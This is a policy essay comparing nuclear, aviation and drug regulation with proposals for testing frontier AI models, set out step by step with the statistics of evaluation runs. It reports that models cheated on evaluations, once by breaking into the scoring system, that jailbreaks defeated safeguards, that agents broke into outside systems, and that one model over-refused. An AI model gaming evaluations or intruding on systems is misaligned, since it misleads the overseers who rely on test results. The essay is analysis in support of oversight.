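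The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but didn't get a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When its owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had by then been complaining for about three years, and its complaints seem to have worked only after the NRC closed the plant. The oil spill commission nonetheless treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power.

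### The price of confidentiality

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. Its officials told Congress's auditors that publication would make plants defensive and less candid (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). This worry is reasonable, because inspectors learn a lot from workers who admit mistakes. Since 1990, NRC inspectors have had to read the reports at the plant, but they may not take copies or base regulatory action on them. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules that the plant has not reported, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

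GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's reports in place of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had done less in two areas because of INPO's work. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was making similar ones. And about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of these notices would have described faulty settings on a type of relief valve. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

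An AI body that copied INPO would have the same effect on CAISI if the government stopped publishing findings because developers already knew them. Confidential grades would also not help a hospital or bank choose between two models. INPO's method can make companies safer, but the public has to take the result on trust. The NRC also publishes its own assessments of nuclear plants. NRC (2026) announced in March that 90 of the 95 reactors it oversees were in the top category.

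### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account. Drawing on well over one hundred interviews, Rees describes "appalling" safety practices before Three Mile Island and gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement afterwards. Before the accident, he writes, each company behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives saw the worst-run plants as a threat to the whole industry. INPO used this fear to establish shared standards and peer pressure, which Rees considers a surprising success for self-regulation.

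The operating figures fit his account. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's numbers, but the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, so INPO would find it hard to invent them.

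It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Interviews can show what executives thought had moved them, but not what would have happened without INPO. Every US nuclear company joined, so members can't be compared with non-members. Federal regulation also became stricter in the same years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) studies how the industry lost the friendly regulators and politicians it had enjoyed since 1954, and concludes that this loss made plants safer. If so, the government deserves part of the credit Rees gives INPO. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the two explanations are hard to separate, because INPO was most effective when the NRC was toughest.

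Fewer emergency shutdowns also don't prove that a catastrophe has become less likely. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting plants for about two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found deep corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a "defining moment" and blamed it partly on the plant's weak safety culture, which INPO's inspections are supposed to catch. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

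Events at the same plant in the 1980s had exposed a different weakness in oversight. According to GAO, NRC inspectors examined the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984 but did not see that its equipment was vulnerable. Soon afterwards, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to the steam generators. The NRC then began inspecting the hardware as well. The yearly audits in Google's AI plan could miss a dangerous model in the same way, so Hassabis's tests of the model itself would be a necessary addition.

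### Which conditions hold for AI developers

| Condition | Electricity | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible disaster | The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 | Three Mile Island | Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, with much less public harm |
| Shared losses | Failures spread along connected lines | Joint liability, a mutual insurer and a common reputation | Mainly a common reputation |
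| A regulator able to act | FERC, but only after 2005 | The NRC, from the start | Export controls, with no link to a test result |

Voluntary rules failed in electricity even though the industry met the first two conditions for decades. A utility that neglected its lines could black out its neighbours, so all utilities had a reason to want good rules, but each could save money by not following them. INPO had no legal powers but did better because it visited every plant, compared the results in front of people whose opinion mattered to the operators, and had the backing of an insurer and a regulator who could make a bad result expensive. A voluntary AI body that only published standards would be in NERC's position before 2003, with rules that companies could ignore.

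Waiting for a disaster is unwise, and even a disaster may not be enough to prompt effective regulation. The 1977 blackout led only to a legal power that the government never used. Congress could act on AI before a catastrophe, but neither electricity nor nuclear power provides a precedent for doing so.

Congress could create shared liability more easily. Suppose a law made the developer at fault pay the first $1 billion of damage from an AI accident, then split the rest equally among five developers, including the one at fault. An $11 billion accident would cost each of the other four $2 billion, giving them a strong reason to check on the fifth beforehand. But the developer at fault would pay only $3 billion, which could make it more careless. Shared liability would therefore be dangerous without inspections and premiums that rise with risk.

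Inspections of AI developers would be harder to arrange than INPO's. In 1979 most electricity companies served separate territories, so one could let another's engineers inspect its plant without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a visiting engineer could learn how a rival's next model works. The oil spill commission had a similar worry about oil companies, whose technology varies more than that of nuclear plants, and it also expected them to want protection from antitrust claims. An AI body would do better to rely on permanent staff and keep rivals' employees off its inspection teams.

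Nuclear companies also had a financial reason to cooperate that AI developers mostly lack. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so many of the improvements INPO asked for also made money. Some AI safety work is also profitable, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. But longer reviews and stricter filters reduce sales, so peer pressure among AI developers would have to work against profit more often than it did at INPO.

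The oil spill commission insisted that industry bodies can supplement a regulator but never replace one. One of its examples raises doubts about the reported plan to put an AI body under the SEC. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to the housing market.

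Even an established regulator can become weaker. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and an NRC staff paper proposes concentrating inspections on the most serious risks. This may be a sensible use of inspectors, but if the changes weaken NRC oversight too much, INPO's members will have less to fear from ignoring INPO.

The commission also wanted any oil safety body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had long opposed stricter safety rules. INPO does not lobby or promote nuclear power, because doing so could damage its credibility and its tax status. An AI body could adopt the same rule against lobbying and promotion from the start, without needing a disaster or an act of Congress to prompt it.

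## A federal agency instead: Amodei's proposal and aircraft certification

FINRA, NERC and INPO all came to depend on a federal agency that could force their members to act. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed starting with a federal agency, a regulator for frontier AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers. The FAA has a long record to judge the idea by, including one notorious failure, the Boeing 737 MAX.

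### Amodei's June proposal

Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he now wants binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to legislate against them, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. The hacking ability of the company's Mythos Preview model persuaded him that the risks had arrived.

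Amodei proposes mandatory testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A qualified third party would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release if the model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism. He published the essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department forced his company's best models off the market.

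Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, released with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts startups, but it would also exempt a company that spent $200 million on a single model that excelled at hacking and sold little of it, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

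Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review that states any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

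The framework is less like the FAA than the essay suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design, whereas the framework doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. It instead gives legislators a set of options for a power to block models. In one version, an agency could fine a developer, bar its next models until it had corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In a more cautious version, the agency would have to sue, and it could do so only over listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own assessment of the danger.

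Anthropic chose a cautious version for the draft bill it circulated in Congress in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill's list omits automated research, the fourth area in June.

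The "imminent" requirement would be hard to meet, because a test before release can show that a model is able to help design a pathogen but not that anybody is about to ask it to. Commerce would also have to convince a judge, whereas in June it had only needed to send Anthropic a letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to change the draft.

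On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. The government could block training as well as release if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, though Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar finds the proposal too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

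### OpenAI's position

OpenAI wants compulsory tests too, but in June it opposed giving the tester a veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress first give CAISI a legal basis, proper funding and the freedom to pay competitive salaries. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

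*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told Congress the same thing that week, urging it to fund Commerce Department testing and not to require approval before release. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked the plan because he thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime.

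OpenAI's plan relies on publicity. A developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to say so in public, where its business customers and insurers would see it. The plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. Both measures would hurt a developer's business, but a developer that feared losing the lead to a rival might well accept that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for specifying the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the whole system would depend, most of which don't exist yet.

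By September OpenAI's language was stronger. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He said voluntary industry standards would complement federal rules, not replace them. He pointed to the June blueprint as the path to follow but didn't say who could block a release.

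The same month, however, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* OpenAI may not want every power in the bill, but its support suggests that it could accept a government veto. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

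Brockman's and Amodei's interests are a reason to discount all this a little. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that has spent millions on candidates who oppose restrictions on AI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the donation was personal. Amodei's interest is that Anthropic can afford the reports and evaluators his rules would require.

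### Who makes the final decision

All three leaders want outsiders to test a small class of very capable models before release, and want the United States to lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* also credits all three with proposing bodies that could limit access to dangerous systems. Of OpenAI's proposals, only Altman's international forum could do this. It would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", in words quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI's domestic plan denied CAISI the power to limit access.

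| | Hassabis, July | Amodei, June | OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An industry-funded body, with federal laboratories | An agency, or private evaluators it authorises | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies |
| When tests become compulsory | After the tests have proved themselves | After Congress passes a law | After CAISI has enough staff and money |
| Who decides on a release | The developer at first, later the body | The developer, unless the government or a court blocks it | The developer |

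### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer begins by applying for a type certificate, which approves a design. The safety rules in force on the application date form the core of the "certification basis", the list of requirements the aircraft has to meet. For an airliner, those rules normally stay fixed for five years, so engineers don't have to keep adapting the design to new ones. The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on how to show that the aircraft meets each requirement, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

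If a design includes a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. This approach would suit AI well, because an agency could respond to a new ability without rewriting its general rules. But special conditions depend on what the agency knows when it writes them. The FAA certified the 787 in 2011, but two batteries overheated badly in January 2013, and the agency grounded the aircraft for about three months.

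The manufacturer runs most of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals. Afterwards the manufacturer must report certain dangerous defects, generally within 24 hours, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet. The agency has estimated that the whole process takes five to nine years for a new type.

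The FAA also controls prototypes. Before a test aircraft can take off, it needs an experimental certificate, which limits where it may fly and who may be on board. A review just before release places no such limits on AI systems during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage in July. Amodei's November proposal is closer to aviation on this point than his June essay was, because it includes risk assessments for internal use.

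The comparison is weakest when it comes to proving safety. FAA guidance allows a failure that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they know how often parts fail. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10).

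An AI agency could copy the FAA's procedure today, but not its standard of proof, because nobody can split a language model into independent parts with known failure rates. Testers have to run the model and count its failures. If they see none in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that safeguards fail less than once in a million conversations would therefore take about 3 million conversations without a failure, and these would have to resemble the ones attackers will have.

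### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The law lets the FAA appoint private people, including a manufacturer's own employees, to make certification findings on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees did this work, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. The acting head of the FAA told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do without delegation. Amodei's plan is therefore modeled on an agency that already depends heavily on industry.

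Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Bad readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reviewed the certification. Their *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. During development, Boeing had more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail, and important FAA staff didn't know.

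According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX (2020), Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees with delegated authority knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

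Delegation explains only part of the FAA's failure. The agency had all the powers that Amodei wants for an AI agency but was slow to use them. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX only after China and many other countries had.

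In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system as sound and concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. Boeing had instead certified it as a variant of a 1960s design, which exempted it from some modern requirements. AI developers also release variants frequently, and OpenAI rightly asks for clear rules on when a new version needs another evaluation.

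Congress kept delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and managers face penalties for interfering with employees who act for the FAA. The FAA approves each of these employees and must let them talk to its specialists. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical new features. In 2024 an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees less likely but still possible.

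Amodei's outside evaluators would be in a better position than Boeing's delegated employees, because they wouldn't work for the developer. They could still miss the equivalent of the ten-second test if the developer didn't mention it. An AI law should therefore copy the duty to disclose, and that duty should cover alarming results from early versions even when the developer thinks it has fixed the problem. The agency would also have to run some tests itself, at least for new kinds of danger, or it would lose the ability to judge other people's tests.

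### Drug review, fees and deadlines

Companies can pay for a regulator without making its decisions, as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, they pay user fees that cover roughly two thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the agency regularly turns applications down.

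In return, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. For drugs with new active ingredients, those periods start 60 days after submission. The money made reviews much faster. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months to about 14 in eight years. If the FDA misses a goal, the drug stays off the market, which is the reverse of OpenAI's rule for CAISI.

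Deadlines seem to affect decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive the most serious type of warning. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they couldn't reproduce the result. The researchers corrected the data and stood by their main finding. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues reported a similar pattern with a wider set of safety problems.

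These studies can't prove that haste caused the harm, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and turn out more dangerous. But even a modest effect should worry anyone designing an AI review, where the deadline would be much shorter.

The fees also let companies influence how the FDA works, though the companies don't decide on individual drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its goals with the industry. Even without fees, reviewers can get too close to a company. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although none of its outside advisers had voted in favour, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely its staff had worked with Biogen.

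### Thirty days for an AI model

Hassabis would give testers up to 30 days, about a tenth of the FDA's standard goal. A Senate bill would give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The gap with the FDA is larger than the difference in days, because FDA reviewers mostly study evidence that the company spent years producing, while AI testers would have to produce much of their own.

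A ten-month review isn't realistic for AI, though. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A model held back for ten months might be obsolete by its release. The wait would also leave defenders without the best tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

The FDA also has a 30-day clock, and it makes a better comparison. A company that wants to start testing a new drug in people must wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. In that time the agency only has to decide whether a small, supervised group may take the drug, not whether it is safe enough to sell. Thirty days could be a sensible limit for AI if the model then went only to selected partners, with a longer review before everyone got access. The limit is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because its developer can't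 take it back after release.

Staffing would limit the agency in any case. If five developers each released six covered models a year, and each review lasted 30 days, an average of about 2.5 reviews would be under way at once. CAISI could assign about 12 people to each, but would then have nobody left to write new tests or monitor older models. Amodei warns in his essay that a large number of AI-designed drugs could overload the FDA, and an AI regulator would face the same problem sooner.

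### Agency or self-regulatory organisation

The usual argument for an SRO is speed, which is a good argument at the beginning. Companies could found a voluntary body without waiting for Congress, while an agency with the power to block releases needs a statute. The advantage shrinks once the tests become compulsory, because a supervising agency then has to approve the body's rules. FINRA needed 32 months for one of its own rules. The FAA's special conditions show that an agency can also settle technical questions case by case.

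An SRO has a more lasting advantage in pay. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, about a fifth of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns. Congress is unlikely to close this gap, but it can narrow it, as it did when it let the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. But much of the scarce expertise on biological weapons and cyberattacks is already inside government. OpenAI's blueprint says no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence and its experience with these weapons.

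In these cases, independence probably had more to do with who did the technical work than with public funding, which is usually assumed to keep a regulator honest. Taxes paid for most of the FAA's certification work, but the agency left much of its analysis to Boeing and deferred to the company. The FDA often turns drug companies down even though they pay for most of its reviews, and its reviewers analyse the trial data themselves. An SRO with its own strong testers could therefore be more independent in practice than an agency that relied on developers' reports.

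But an SRO would still have the companies on its board, and the agency's supporters reasonably argue that the government could match its technical advantages by using private testers while keeping the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let approved private assurers gradually take over the checking, as long as the government could always act when they failed. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a similar demand of the common standards AI companies offered the G7 in June. An agency could also charge fees, as the FDA does, which would remove another of the SRO's advantages. Having a public official make the final decision would also avoid most of the constitutional problems with private regulators.

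Political control is the best argument against the agency. A president could use it to delay the models of a company he disliked, or to go easy on a friend's. CAISI lost one director after four days amid worries about his ties to Anthropic. An SRO would reduce the White House's influence over test results, but not by much, because the courts expect the supervising agency to be able to overrule the SRO.

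Amodei's protections are more direct. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could get a fast court review. Congress could go further and require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it blocked a release or allowed one against its testers' advice. Requiring a judge's approval before any block would protect developers best, but the agency would need the power to delay an open-weight release briefly without that approval and defend the delay in court afterwards.

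## How a common test of a frontier model would run

Whether an industry body or a federal agency is in charge of testing, someone has to run the model, count the results and decide what they mean. Outside evaluators already do much of this work before major releases, but their methods differ, and the developer normally decides what to do about the results.

### A 30-day review, step by step

Hassabis allows up to 30 days for a review but doesn't divide them up. One workable timetable would look like this:

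| Step | Days | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the model is covered | Before day 1 | The NSA for hacking ability; other testers choose models case by case |
| Set up secure access | 1–3 | Government and private testers, by agreement with the developer |
| Measure full ability without safeguards | 4–18 | Government and private testers |
| Test the safeguards | 4–18 | Government and private testers |
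| Compare the results with a threshold | 19–20 | Mostly the developer, using its own thresholds |
| Write the report | 21–23 | The testers, though the developer often publishes the summary |
| Hear the developer's reply | 24–26 | Nobody, under a fixed procedure |
| Decide on the release | 27–30 | The developer, unless the government intervenes |
| Retest after changes | Later | The testers, occasionally |

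Before the review starts, a developer needs to know whether its model is covered. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Training computation can be a rough guide, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The developer would then submit one fixed version of the model, because further training could make the results outdated before the review ended.

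Limited access restricts what testers can find. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the private evaluator Apollo Research had three days to test it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Access can also depend on politics. That month, AISI risked losing access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models altogether, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

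Astra's results show how much refusals can distort a test of ability. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. It answered 63% correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But Astra refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, and testing a version trained without refusals would give a better estimate.

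Drawing out a model's full ability takes time and computing power. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do something, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without any expert advice. It succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. A tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. AISI has also found that raising the limits on computing power changes the measured ability of AI agents, according to a summary on its *Blog*.

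The safeguards need their own tests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that the evaluator SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Both figures matter because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. OpenAI also let four private organisations attack the safeguards and told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

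The testers would then compare the results with thresholds that someone else had set beforehand. On a virology test, OpenAI's threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. On another biology test, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology because it passed the threshold on three of four tests. That seems a sensible precaution, but a common protocol would need a rule, set in advance, for combining mixed results, or each developer would argue for the combination that suited it.

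The report should give the exact test conditions, and the developer should be able to correct factual errors but not edit the conclusions. Errors are likely. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after the release because it had configured the test wrongly. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published its own account of Astra's behavior in simulated attacks, which would be too late for a review meant to inform the release decision.

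Someone other than the tester should make the final decision on release. The Federation of American Scientists takes this separation of roles from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test the services and officials authorise them. The official could allow the model's release, limit it to selected partners or hold it until the developer fixed a problem. If the fix was a new filter, the testers would only need to repeat the safeguard tests, as CAISI did for Fable 5. If the developer had trained the model further, they would also have to measure the model's ability again.

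### Why the protocol must be common

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its tools and memory. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. If a rule set a threshold of 80%, whether Astra reached it would depend on which of the two harnesses was used.

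A common protocol should require both scores and apply the threshold to the higher one. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but an attacker would use whichever harness worked best, so the higher score is a better measure of danger.

Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. METR estimated a "time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Other testers face the same choice. AISI, for example, found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

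Neither way of counting is obviously right. A model that breaks into the scoring system to read the answer hasn't solved the task, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems. The best solution is to report cheating separately and have an expert check whether the cheat was itself dangerous.

A common protocol would have to set the harness, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and treatment of cheating before the review began. AISI is working with industry on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

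### How many runs are enough

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a model to complete a 32-step break-in at a company. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Other results on this network include 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to show that the true success rates behind those two results differ.

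If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, the interval is 26% to 88%, so the two overlap widely. If a model with a true success rate of 45% took the ten-attempt test twice, its two scores would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, testers would need about 42 attempts from each.

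A score of zero is also easy to misread. With only a few runs, the 3/*n* rule mentioned in connection with aircraft safety gives a bound that is a little too high. The exact bound comes from setting the chance of no success in *n* independent runs, (1 − *p*)^n, equal to 5%, where *p* is the model's true success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 runs, this upper bound is about 26%. It falls to about 3% for 100 runs, and testers need about 300 runs to get it below 1%.

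Suppose the law barred the release of any model that could complete a simulated attack more than 20% of the time. Ten failures in ten attempts would not show that a model was below this threshold; that would take 14 failures in a row. A model with 3 successes in 10 would be harder to classify, because its interval extends well to both sides of 20%. If the government had to prove that the model was over the threshold, the developer could release it. If the developer had to prove that it was under, the release would have to wait for more runs. The protocol should specify who bears the burden of proof, since that choice could decide more cases than the threshold itself.

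Testers can run a model more times. On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%, so the difference between the newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be luck.

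The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and testers could run many of them at once. Staff time to read the transcripts would be a tighter constraint. AISI has published a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty is high, which would help a small staff focus on the close cases.

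But 300 attempts at one simulated network show only how reliably the model attacks that network. Zero Energy had no human defenders or cloud services, so it was unlike most companies' systems. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for ability in a simulation, but a real company with an alert security team might stop the same attack.

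### Joint tests so far

The British and American institutes have tested several models together, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they examined before release in late 2024. Each institute ran its own tests in areas such as biology and hacking, so they divided the work more than they followed a single protocol. The American institute found that o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), against 14 (35%) for the best model it was compared with.

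Sonnet was well ahead of other models in biological research, while o1 had unusual problems with reliability and tools, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* reports that publicly available jailbreaks defeated Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. In July 2026 the two institutes also assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That assessment appeared within days of the model's unveiling, which shows that the two governments can work together quickly.

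In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models, each using its own alignment tests with some of the external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with misuse, although o3 did well on many of Anthropic's tests.

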